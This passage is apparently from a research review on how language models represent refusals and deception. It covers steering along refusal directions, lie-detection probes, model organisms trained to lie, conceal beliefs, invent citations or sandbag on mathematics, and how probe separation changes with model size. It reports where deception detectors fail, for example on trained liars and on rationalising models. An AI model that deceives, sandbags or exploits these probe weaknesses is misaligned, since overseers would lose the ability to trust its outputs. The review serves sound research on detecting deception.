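Kazei then tested whether a refusal direction affects what Qwen writes. He added it once, to the hidden state at the last prompt token, for 30 questions of each kind. The strengths in the table are fractions of a typical hidden state's length, and a negative strength pushes the state away from refusal.

| Original response | Result | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
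|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | Judged a refusal | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Judged a refusal | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Judged wrong | 77% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Judged correct | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

Pushing the hidden state towards refusal nearly always changed the opening of the response, but only 30% of the wrong answers became full refusals. In one case the model began "As of 2024" and then named the wrong director for a film. Forcing the word "As" without changing the hidden state led to refusals 37% of the time. The direction therefore seems to control how the response begins, and the rest seems to follow from the text already written.

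Pushing the model away from refusal mostly turned refusals into confabulations and left correct answers almost unchanged. If the refusal direction also encoded truth, pushing along it would probably change whether the answers were correct. The direction seems to control whether this model answers, but not to add or remove the facts it needs to answer correctly.

Random directions of the same length had much weaker effects in Qwen at moderate strengths. Gemma gave a similar result. At moderate strengths, 30% to 40% of its wrong answers became refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Llama produced too few wrong answers for a firm conclusion.

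### Why a confabulation is not a lie

A confabulating model has no correct answer to conceal, so its hidden states may lack the conflict between belief and statement that a lie involves. Kazei searched 32,768 sparse-autoencoder features and found one that marked refusal openings but none that marked wrong answers comparably well. This makes sense if a confabulating model is answering as it normally does but without the relevant fact, but it doesn't show that lies also lack such a feature.

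The token position is another problem. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe for this spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.53 at the last prompt token and 0.93 on response tokens. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest responses classified correctly, so chance is 0.5. Repeating Kazei's measurement on such lies could therefore show no difference from honest answers simply because the measurement reads the hidden state too early.

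Kazei's refusals also differ from safety refusals. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) computed separate directions in Qwen3-4B for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. They used 64 pairs of prompts for each direction and built both prompts in a pair from the same template. Steering along one direction also affected the other kinds of refusal. This supports Son and colleagues' finding of a shared component, but it doesn't mean that the centroids coincide.

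### Truth directions and sycophantic lies

Distance from refusals can miss a difference between lies and honest answers only if such a difference exists. Ying and colleagues looked for one in Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They also transferred to some earlier tests in which models lied to achieve a goal.

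The same probes barely detected sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect these lies, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions without context. They then asked again with a made-up biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie and compared it with a case in which the model kept its original answer despite seeing the same question and biography.

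Because an expert's opinion is also evidence, a model that switches its answer may now represent the new answer as true. In that case, the answer is not deceptive and a truth probe should not flag it. The low AUROC could therefore reflect some wrong labels as well as a different representation of lying.

The probes also scored about 0.55 on a dataset in which true statements counted as lies because the user expected false ones. The prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on this dataset scored 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. The reversed labels probably explain much of the low score, since a probe trained to classify true statements as lies should do worse than chance on ordinary statements.

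A single probe trained on all the domains worked well on each of them, so the failures don't show that a general direction is missing. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions of varying generality, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of them. In their steering tests, however, domain-specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while the general direction slightly lowered it.

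Probes transferred less well after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation between sycophantic lying and other kinds of truth might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they show only that the two changes occur together. Models also learn most of their refusal behaviour in post-training, so lies and refusals could both change position in latent space at this stage. No one has measured whether sycophantic lies end up nearer to refusals.

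*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports more overlap between sycophancy and lying. In six models, the mean-difference directions for the two had cosine similarities of 0.44 to 0.73. But shuffling the labels also produced high similarities, with 95th percentiles of 0.30 to 0.50. In Llama-3.1-8B, the real similarity of 0.44 was only slightly above the 95th percentile of 0.38. The two results are compatible if the directions share a component too weak for a probe trained on one to detect the other reliably.

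### Types of deception

Telling a model to lie is the easiest way to obtain deceptive completions, but a detector that works on instructed lies may fail on spontaneous ones. For example, the detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.94 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 in Llama-3.3-70B, but only 9% and 4% of the deceptive responses in the two tests were spontaneous. The paired AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.72 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed deception.

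Luikham found better transfer in Llama-3.1-70B. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception, and the best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.89 on spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it has to learn something more general. The prompt stated the true fact in every scenario, which may make these lies easier to detect than lies about a model's own knowledge or goals.

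Directions from the two settings were partly aligned at the response tokens, with cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication (the model invents something) and 0.44 for omission (it leaves something out). At the last prompt token, the similarities were close to zero, but directions from that token were the most effective for steering. This is another case where the best position for detecting a behaviour differs from the best position for changing it.

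Transfer was much worse when the probe had to identify the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, it recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Some omissions mislead without asserting anything false, so they are not deceptive completions in the sense used here. Omissions also withhold information, as refusals do, so they might be closer to refusals in latent space than fabrications are, though this too is untested.

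Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tried to match probes to types of deception in Gemma 2 9B. They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 types, including exaggeration, evasion, bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. For each pair, they trained a probe to tell which instruction preceded simple factual statements. They cut off the end of each statement so that the probe had to detect an intention to deceive before it was clear from the content whether the statement was true.

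On ten deception datasets, a standard pair of instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative raised it to 0.721, and choosing the best type for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because the researchers selected each probe on the same dataset they used to score it. Probes trained directly on a dataset separated the groups almost perfectly in nine of the ten, with an AUROC of at least 0.993, but a direction learned on simple statements often did not separate them well.

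A probe can score highly at detecting deception without access to the deceiving model's beliefs. *AgentDecept* tested a probe for falsified reports by AI agents and found an AUROC of 0.979. The agents were Gemini models, but the hidden states came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the agents' transcripts. The probe had no access to what Gemini represented as true, so it must have detected evidence of falsification in the text. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive transcripts.

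### Models trained to lie

An AI system that acquired a hidden goal in training might lie about it without any instruction in the prompt. Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms to study this kind of lying. Some concealed a belief about the user's gender. Others invented academic citations, promoted themselves or deliberately did badly at mathematics, and then denied it.

The three detectors tested use hidden states or word probabilities. The Apollo probe averages over the response, and the Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question. Unrelated Questions uses the probabilities of yes and no in reply to 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie. The table gives median results.

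| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fall in balanced accuracy exaggerates how much signal the Apollo probe lost. The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes ranked trained lies equally well, but the Apollo probe's threshold, set on ordinary instructions, transferred badly. Even with the best threshold, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of only about 0.68 if the scores were normally distributed with equal spread.

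Training was not the only cause of the decline. The Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions still performed poorly when Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to make ordinary models conceal the user's gender, so these detectors seem to work poorly on this kind of denial even when the model is following an instruction. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning is a more likely explanation for its decline.

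A judge model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. The comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the hidden belief appeared in the written reasoning. Lies would be harder for the judge to detect if a model kept its belief out of the reasoning too.

Earlier tests are hard to interpret because the models that were supposedly lying may not have held the relevant beliefs. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence of belief in most of them. The creators of three families had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One group wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", meaning deliberately underperforming. If such a model is only producing a conditioned response, a lie detector is right not to flag it, but the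 test records a miss. A detector that does flag it may be picking up unusual behaviour instead of a lie.

The evidence of belief was stronger in one family, which concealed the user's gender, but it was also incomplete. A model trained to treat the user as female still assumed the user was male in 23% of new situations. Some prompted tests have a similar weakness, since a model told to play a role may sincerely adopt the role's beliefs.

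*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models with equally hostile behaviour, one of which has learned to rationalise it. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, a probe for deceptive intent gave the rationalising model scores close to those of an honest model. If the model represents its justifications as true, it isn't lying, and even a perfect lie detector would miss it. Its answers would then be close to honest ones in latent space even though its behaviour was dangerous.

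Errors in setting thresholds can also distort results. The original evaluation of the Apollo probe reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary responses. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the probe's final score was the average across each response. Correcting this reduced the detection rate to 73.2%.

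Hollinsworth and colleagues later obtained much better results on hidden goals. They compared two model organisms that both denied having the same goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. They removed the chain of thought so that the transcripts had the same structure. Their best probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and at its usual threshold it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. They had trained it on lies that contradicted something earlier in a conversation, not on these models' denials.

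This is strong evidence that hidden states can distinguish a false denial from a true one. Because the denials came from differently trained models, some of the separation might reflect other differences between the models. The probe was a small transformer that combined hidden states from six layers and many tokens, making it far more flexible than a linear probe. Its success therefore doesn't show that a single direction, or a distance from one centroid, would detect the same difference.

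## How separation changes with model size

Xu measured the gap between refusals and harmful completions in a model with about a billion parameters, while Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on models with up to a trillion. If separation depends on size, results from one end of this range may not hold at the other. The evidence differs for recognising harm, refusing and lying, and much of it comes from comparing models that differ in more than size.

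### Putting different sizes on one scale

A larger model usually has more layers, more features in each hidden state, and hidden states of a different typical length. Any of these can change a raw distance without making the groups easier to tell apart. *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 layers and 2,048 features for Llama-3.2-1B, and 28 layers and 3,072 features for Llama-3.2-3B. If the 3B model's extra features duplicated existing ones, Euclidean distances would be about 22% larger (√1.5 ≈ 1.22), but no probe could separate the groups any better.

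Layers with the same number aren't comparable across model sizes either. Layer 12 is three-quarters of the way through the 1B model but less than halfway through the 3B model. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that hidden states get exponentially longer with depth in every model tested, and that the growth pattern differs even within a family. Comparing layers at the same relative depth helps, although the same processing may still occur at different relative depths in two models.

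Width causes a further problem if a researcher measures separation on the same prompts that defined the direction. Suppose two groups of n hidden states don't differ at all, and their D features vary independently and equally. The two sample means will still differ slightly in every feature. Along the line between those means, the groups will appear to be separated by:

d ≈ √(2D / n)

Measuring separation on the same prompts used to find the direction inflates d, and the inflation grows with the number of features. With 100 prompts per group, independent features and no real difference between the groups, d would be 4.2 for a model with 896 features and 7.8 for one with 3,072. Real features are strongly correlated, so the actual inflation is much smaller, but it could still produce a false trend with model size. Measuring separation on new prompts avoids this inflation.

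In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show how a false trend with model size can arise. They steered five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris. When they added each model's raw concept direction at a fixed strength and layer, the effect grew steadily with model size. But the raw direction's length ranged from 12% to 27% of a hidden state's length, with no clear relation to model size, so the relative strength of the steering differed between models. The trend disappeared when they corrected any one of three things: the relative strength, the measure of the effect, or the choice of layer and strength.

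Using a fixed layer could also make steering seem to fail in larger models. When Wu and colleagues steered two-thirds of the way through the network, 88% of concepts passed their tests in the 1.7B model but only 25% did in the 4B model. When they chose the layer and strength using other concepts, 100% and 79% passed. Across all five models, the corrected effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate increase with size is still possible.

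These tests concerned concept steering, but the same problems apply to distances from refusals. Dividing each hidden state by its length removes one of these problems and apparently loses little information. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that probes worked about as well on normalised states as on raw ones, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. The lengths were fairly uniform in the later layers of Llama and Qwen models but varied much more in Gemma, so normalising would change the distances more in Gemma.

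A fair comparison keeps the model family, training recipe, data, relative depth and metric the same, and changes only the size. The training recipe is the hardest to control. Wu and colleagues point out that even the Qwen3 models come from separate training runs, so a difference between two of them could be due to their training rather than their size.

Keeping the data the same is also difficult, because completions depend on the model. If each model writes its own, the groups reflect its real behaviour, but a small model's deceptive completions may be clumsier than a larger model's, or its refusals may be worded differently. Giving every model the same transcripts keeps the wording constant, but one model may represent a statement as false while another represents it as true.

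### Harm recognition

Even very small models represent whether an ordinary request is harmful. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted a direction in each of 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The average AUROC was 0.982 on test prompts that included several datasets not used for fitting. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the AUROC stayed between 0.98 and 0.99 from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters.

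AUROCs this high leave little room for improvement. If the scores in each group followed a normal distribution, an AUROC of 0.98 would correspond to a d of 2.9 and an AUROC of 0.99 to a d of 3.3. A real increase in separation could therefore change the AUROC by only 0.01. The share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate is more sensitive. It averaged about 80% across the 12 models but varied by as much as 34 percentage points between models that all had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Comparing model sizes on this measure might reveal a trend that AUROC misses.

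At these sizes, a model's recognition of harm doesn't depend on its ability to refuse. The 12 models included base models and versions from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. These modified versions had AUROCs within 0.003 of those of the ordinary chat models. A small model that rarely refuses may therefore still represent harm clearly.

All of Llorente-Saguer's prompts were single, cleanly formatted requests in English. Model size may matter more for harm that depends on context or that the user has disguised. For plain requests, size appears to have little, if any, effect on harm recognition between 0.8 and 9 billion parameters.

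### Refusal

Hildebrandt and colleagues compared six models of up to about 3 billion parameters, two from each of three families. They reduced the hidden states to a low-dimensional map and calculated a separation score for harmful and harmless prompts. The score is the average distance within the groups minus the average distance between them, after rescaling for the spread and number of dimensions. It is 0 when the groups overlap completely and around −1 when they are very well separated.

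The table gives the best score in any layer for two kinds of map. PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most, while UMAP is a nonlinear method designed to keep neighbouring points together.

| Family | Sizes compared | PCA score | UMAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B → 3B | −0.45 → −0.51 | −0.69 → −0.80 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5B → 1.5B | −0.46 → −0.44 | −0.87 → −0.89 |
| Bloom | 560M → 3B | −0.41 → −0.40 | −0.65 → −0.66 |

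Separation improves noticeably with size only in the Llama family. With PCA, the smaller Qwen model scored better than the larger Bloom model, so family seems to matter at least as much as size in this range. The UMAP scores are harder to interpret because the method can exaggerate the separation between clusters. None of these scores has an error estimate, and with only two models per family, a difference of 0.02 means very little.

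The study also provides less evidence about refusal than its title suggests, because Hildebrandt and colleagues grouped prompts by source dataset (AdvBench for harmful prompts, Alpaca for harmless ones), not by whether the model refused them. When Llorente-Saguer used the same two sources, the AdvBench prompts all ended in a full stop and the Alpaca prompts usually didn't, so punctuation alone separated them almost perfectly. If Hildebrandt and colleagues' copies had the same difference, it could help explain why the smallest Qwen model reached its best PCA score in the first layer.

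Matched prompts reduce this problem. *Refusal Representation in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct*, an online write-up of a small replication, pairs each harmful request with a similar safe one and reports a d of 4.64 between the two groups in layer 8, rising to 6.84 in layer 15 of 16. These values may be somewhat inflated if the same prompts were used to define and test the directions. Still, the model evidently represents the difference between harmful and safe requests, despite its small size.

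Despite this strong separation, no single direction controlled the model's refusals. Removing the direction found at any one layer left most refusals in place. Directions from different layers also had little in common unless the layers were close together, which suggests that refusal spans several dimensions. Measuring only one projection could therefore underestimate how distinct the model's refusals are.

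The companion page, *Refusal Structure Across Models*, extends the test to seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. One direction was largely sufficient to control refusal in two Qwen models with 1.7 and 1.8 billion parameters, a 2B Gemma model and Llama-3.1-8B. It was not sufficient in Llama-3.2-1B or Llama-3.2-3B, and Phi-3-mini fell in between. Small size can't fully explain these results, since the Qwen models are smaller than Llama-3.2-3B. The comparison among Llama models doesn't isolate size either, because the 8B model comes from a different release than the other two.

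Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction could control refusal in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Wollschläger and colleagues add that larger Qwen2.5 models seem to support refusal cones with more dimensions, perhaps because wider hidden states have room for more distinct directions. These findings are compatible, because a model may have one direction that controls refusal well and several others that also control it.

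Steering may have a weaker effect in larger models. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, gave three Llama 2 chat models a choice between a refusing and a complying answer. They steered each model along its own refusal direction and found that the largest effect in any layer shrank as the models grew. They summarised the decline with a formula, where x is the number of parameters in billions:

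peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

The formula gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so nearly all of the decline occurs between 7B and 13B. It has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three models, so it is more a description of these models than a scaling law. Wu and colleagues' objection about doses also applies, because Ali and colleagues didn't scale the steering vectors to the length of each model's hidden states.

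*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tests whether harmful generation and general ability depend on different weights. In Qwen models, the two were inseparable at 1.5B, separable at 7B with a significant loss of ability, and most separable at 14B and 32B. If the weights become more specialised with size, the hidden states of harmful completions might become more distinct too, but the study didn't measure that.

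There is little evidence that size by itself changes how far refusals lie from other responses. Studies of small models show large differences between model families, and studies that include larger models mostly test control over behaviour.

### Deception

The broadest evidence on size concerns prompted lies. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. They chose trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, then had the model answer once under a prompt encouraging honesty and once under a prompt encouraging a lie. The evaluation used about 5,000 responses, drawn from 64 prompts of each kind.

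All four detectors tended to be more accurate on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and capability was 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly. Only the Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes use hidden states, so the other two detectors' scores don't measure separation in latent space.

These correlations are with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability, not with parameter count. Larger models don't always score higher on the index. Llama 3.3 70B scores 14, while the newer and much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scores 27.

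Cooney and colleagues also report results for each model, so readers can compare sizes within a family. The table lists balanced accuracy for the two hidden-state detectors, with models ordered by total parameters.

| Family | Sizes | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4B, 8B, 14B, 30B, 32B | 0.64, 0.74, 0.87, 0.86, 0.74 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.80, 0.82, 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B, 27B, 35B, 122B | 0.89, 0.95, 0.88, 0.86 | 0.82, 0.93, 0.88, 0.92 |
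| Gemma 3 | 12B, 27B | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.72, 0.78 |
| Gemma 4 | 2B, 4B, 26B, 31B | 0.79, 0.83, 0.91, 0.95 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.77, 0.68 |
| gpt-oss | 20B, 120B | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.74, 0.72 |

The largest model separates better than the smallest in four of the five families with the Apollo probe, but in only three with the Did-You-Lie probe. Among the families with more than two models, only Gemma 4 improves with each increase in size, and only with the Apollo probe. Total parameter count is also an ambiguous measure of size, because some of these models use a small share of their parameters for each token. The 35B Qwen3.5 model uses about 3 billion, fewer than the 4B model.

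Training appears to matter more than size in at least one case. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B have about the same number of parameters, but the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.64 on the older model and 0.89 on the newer one, a larger difference than between any two sizes within a family. However, the probe reached 0.84 on Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same capability score as Qwen3-4B. Size might therefore make some difference at a given level of capability, though one pair of models from different families is weak evidence.

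A low score can also result from a weakness in the detector. On the 31B Gemma 4 model, the Apollo probe scored 0.95 and the Did-You-Lie probe only 0.68, so the model's hidden states contained information about lying that the second probe missed. As with the trained liars, a badly placed threshold could also lower balanced accuracy without reducing separation.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found a steeper trend with size within Qwen2.5. They had the models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained a probe on the last token's hidden state to tell the two apart. Accuracy was around chance in the 1.5B model and 70% to 80% in the 7B and 14B models. They could also remove more directions from the larger models before the probe stopped working, though wider hidden states have more directions to remove.

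Some of this trend may arise because the smaller model deceives less reliably. A judge classified 66.5% of the 1.5B model's attempted deceptions as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. This can't account for the whole difference, because even if every failed attempt had stayed in the data labelled as a lie, a perfect detector would have been about 83% accurate on the small model, assuming equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples.

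A more serious problem is that the 1.5B model may not have been able to answer the questions correctly. Boxo and colleagues selected questions for factual recall and for how easily someone could argue for each option, not for whether the model could answer them. A model that can't identify the right answer can argue for a wrong one without asserting anything it represents as false. The probe may therefore have failed on the 1.5B model partly because there were few real lies to detect. Cooney and colleagues' neutral-prompt check makes this less likely in their results.

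When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained falsehood probes on nine models, every type of probe scored far lower on the smallest model of each family.

Kazei's size control gave a different result for a related distinction. The table shows the margin of his correctness probes over prompt-only classifiers on PopQA.

| Model | Margin on PopQA |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.35 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.77 points |
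| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.94 points |

More than doubling the model size within Qwen3 added only 1.4 points, while the Llama model had a much larger margin despite being smaller than Qwen3-4B. Kazei suggests that post-training explains the difference. Llama 3's developers added a stage that trained the model to refuse questions it tended to get confidently wrong, and the Qwen3 technical reports describe nothing similar. He didn't test this hypothesis by changing the training.

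These probes measure correctness, not refusal or lying, so Kazei's result doesn't contradict the findings on deception. It does show how easily a difference between model families could be mistaken for an effect of size. The control is limited, because the margin for Qwen3-4B ranged from 2.3 to 11.6 points across repeated samples and none of Kazei's models had more than about 4 billion parameters. A larger effect could appear in larger models.

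Overall, detectors of prompted lies work better on more capable models and often work poorly on the smallest ones. It is unclear how much of this is due to parameter count, because greater capability often comes with newer training methods, better knowledge and more reliable lying.

### The missing comparisons

No published study seems to have measured the distance from refusals to harmful completions across several sizes of one model family. Xu's measurements cover only one small model. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) includes experiments on models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, but these are about detecting harmful prompts, and detection can succeed whether or not the model refuses. No one appears to have measured the distance from a refusal centroid to deceptive completions at any model size.

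The evidence on trained liars has a similar gap, because Cooney and colleagues built all 13 of their model organisms from two closely related 27B models. Their detectors performed poorly on these models, but that result doesn't show how size affects detection. A larger model might hold a hidden belief more consistently, which could make its lies easier to detect, or it might represent its lies in a way that probes trained on prompted lies miss.

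Filling these gaps would take a series of models that differ in size but share their pretraining data and refusal training. Researchers could give them the same prompts, label each response by what the model did, and measure separation on held-out examples at each model's best layer. Kazei proposes a complementary experiment that changes the post-training recipe within one model family and repeats the measurements at 7 billion parameters or more.

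## What internal collapse would mean and the evidence for it

Suppose that a researcher runs such a comparison and finds refusals and deceptive completions lying almost on top of each other in one of the models. The obvious conclusion is that the distinction has collapsed inside that model. But researchers use the word "collapse" for at least three different things:

- Lost separation means that no readout of the hidden states can tell the groups apart.
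- Compression means that the hidden states of a group occupy only a few dimensions.
- Disconnection means that the groups still differ, but the difference no longer governs what the model does.

Evidence for one of these kinds of collapse can count against another. Compression can make groups easier to separate, and disconnection is possible only if the groups are separable.

### A small example of each

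To illustrate lost separation, suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and refusals and deceptive completions both form a round cloud centred at (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1. If the groups are equally large, any rule for telling them apart will be right half the time. A single readout that beats chance on new examples would refute the claim that separation is lost, as long as it isn't detecting something incidental such as the topic. Failed readouts support the claim only weakly, because another kind of readout might succeed. For instance, if refusals were spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and deceptive completions around a circle of radius 3 with the same centre, the centroids would coincide and no linear probe would have an AUROC above 0.5, but distance from the centre would separate the groups perfectly.

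Internal collapse is almost impossible if it means that no readout of any kind can separate the completions. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under ordinary training two different texts almost never give exactly the same hidden state at their last token. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions. Their algorithm can reconstruct a text exactly from one layer's hidden states at every position, and a person could then read the text and label it. The proof has exceptions, such as quantised models, which store rounded numbers. It also doesn't guarantee that a simple probe, or the model's own later layers, could use the difference between hidden states. A useful claim of lost separation therefore has to specify which readouts fail, such as linear probes and small neural networks at any layer.

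Two groups of states can be compressed and still be easy to separate. Suppose each state has three numbers, with every refusal at (0, 0, t) and every harmful completion at (5, 0, t), where t varies from −10 to 10. Each group lies on a line and so has only one dimension, but a cutoff of 2.5 on the first number separates them perfectly. An extreme form of compression, called neural collapse, occurs late in the training of image classifiers. The states for each class shrink towards the class mean and the means spread out evenly, so the classes become as distinct as possible. Compression would be refuted if a group's states varied by similar amounts in many directions around the group's mean.

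As an example of disconnection, suppose the first number represents harm. It is 6 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the model refuses when it exceeds 3. Fine-tuning leaves the numbers unchanged, but the later layers no longer use the first number, so the model answers everything. A probe can still identify every harmful request. This would not be disconnection if raising the first number still made the model refuse, or if the number no longer differed between harmful and harmless requests.

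### The argument from a small gap

The argument that a small gap shows lost separation has several steps:

1. The centroids of refusals and deceptive completions are close together in a sample.
2. They are therefore close together in general.
3. The two groups therefore overlap.
4. They overlap at every layer and token, and not just where the researcher looked.
5. The model therefore can't tell them apart.
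6. It once could, so the distinction has collapsed.

Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025) make the strongest published case for this kind of reasoning in *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*, though for safe and unsafe text instead of refusals and lies. They argue that real alignment should affect how hidden states cluster, and that weak clustering can reveal misalignment even when the model's outputs look fine. The argument has some force, because a model computes its output from its hidden states and so can't treat two groups differently unless it represents some difference between them. Borah and colleagues also cite evidence that safety fine-tuning moves the hidden states of safe and unsafe prompts apart, which would make a shrinking gap a natural warning sign.

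Generalizing from a sample to the model's states is reasonable if the sample is large and the groups are well matched, though flaws in sampling or design can undermine it. Borah and colleagues' groups differ in much more than safety. Their safe prompts are exam-style questions, such as which planet is known as the Red Planet, while their unsafe prompts include hate speech and requests for help with crimes. Even a model with no safety training would probably separate these by topic.

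The step from close centroids to overlapping groups is the weakest, because it ignores how the states vary. Borah and colleagues' index is a weighted sum of two standard clustering measures. For two groups of equal size, both measures turn out to be multiples of the same ratio:

ratio = (distance between centroids)² / (average squared distance from a state to its own centroid)

This is twice Xu's signal-to-noise ratio, so it has the same weakness. In the earlier two-feature example, where the features had standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.20 and the best linear probe has an AUROC of 0.998. Doubling the spread of the noisy feature cuts the ratio to 0.05 but leaves the AUROC at 0.998. Removing the difference in the quiet feature cuts the ratio only to 0.16, but the AUROC falls to 0.61. The index would therefore show a larger loss when the probe is unaffected than when its AUROC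 drops sharply. The index also depends on the number of prompts, and with the default weights, going from 1,000 to 2,000 prompts roughly doubles the score.

Weak clusters are also normal for distinctions that models clearly use. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) grouped the hidden states of 14 models by the next token, then sorted those tokens into ten broad categories that partly match parts of speech. In 13 of the models, differences between categories made up 4% to 12% of the variance, while variation among states that preceded the same token made up 79% to 91%. Abrahao argues that this variation stores context the model needs, and proves for a binary case that the states in a category can't shrink to a point if the choice of token within it depends on context. By the same reasoning, refusals that mention the topic of the request probably have to stay spread out.

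Generalising from one layer and token to all of them is partly defensible. Borah and colleagues learn a weight for each layer to separate safe from unsafe text, so their result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of layer. The choice of token still matters, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' results.

If the groups overlapped at every layer and token, for every reasonable readout, the model could hardly distinguish them. Most refusals and deceptive completions can't overlap this completely once the response has begun, because the model has to produce different words for each. Such overlap is a serious possibility mainly before the response begins, or when both groups use the same words, as with true and false claims not to know an answer.

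Showing that a model lost the separation, rather than never having it, requires a measurement from before the supposed collapse. Even then, a shrinking gap can mislead, because the gap can shrink while the model improves. Abrahao tracked the category share of the variance through the training of Pythia, a family of open models. The share peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps, fell to between 5% and 7% by mid-training, and partly recovered in four of six model sizes, while the models' predictions improved throughout.

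### FlowLens and the share of safety data

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, report that fine-tuning on refusals causes a "geometric collapse". In one large set of refusals, they found that only 4.8% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. They suspected that training on such repetitive text distorts a model's hidden states and makes it refuse harmless requests.

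To test this, they fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 examples each, varying the share of safety data. Their tool, FlowLens, pools the hidden states at the last token of each prompt from every layer, subtracts their mean and finds the directions in which they vary most. They estimated the data's dimension at 2.98, so they kept three directions. The score is the absolute cosine similarity between each model's third direction and that of the model trained without safety data.

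| Share of safety data | Score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 79% |
| 50% | 0.82 | 86% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

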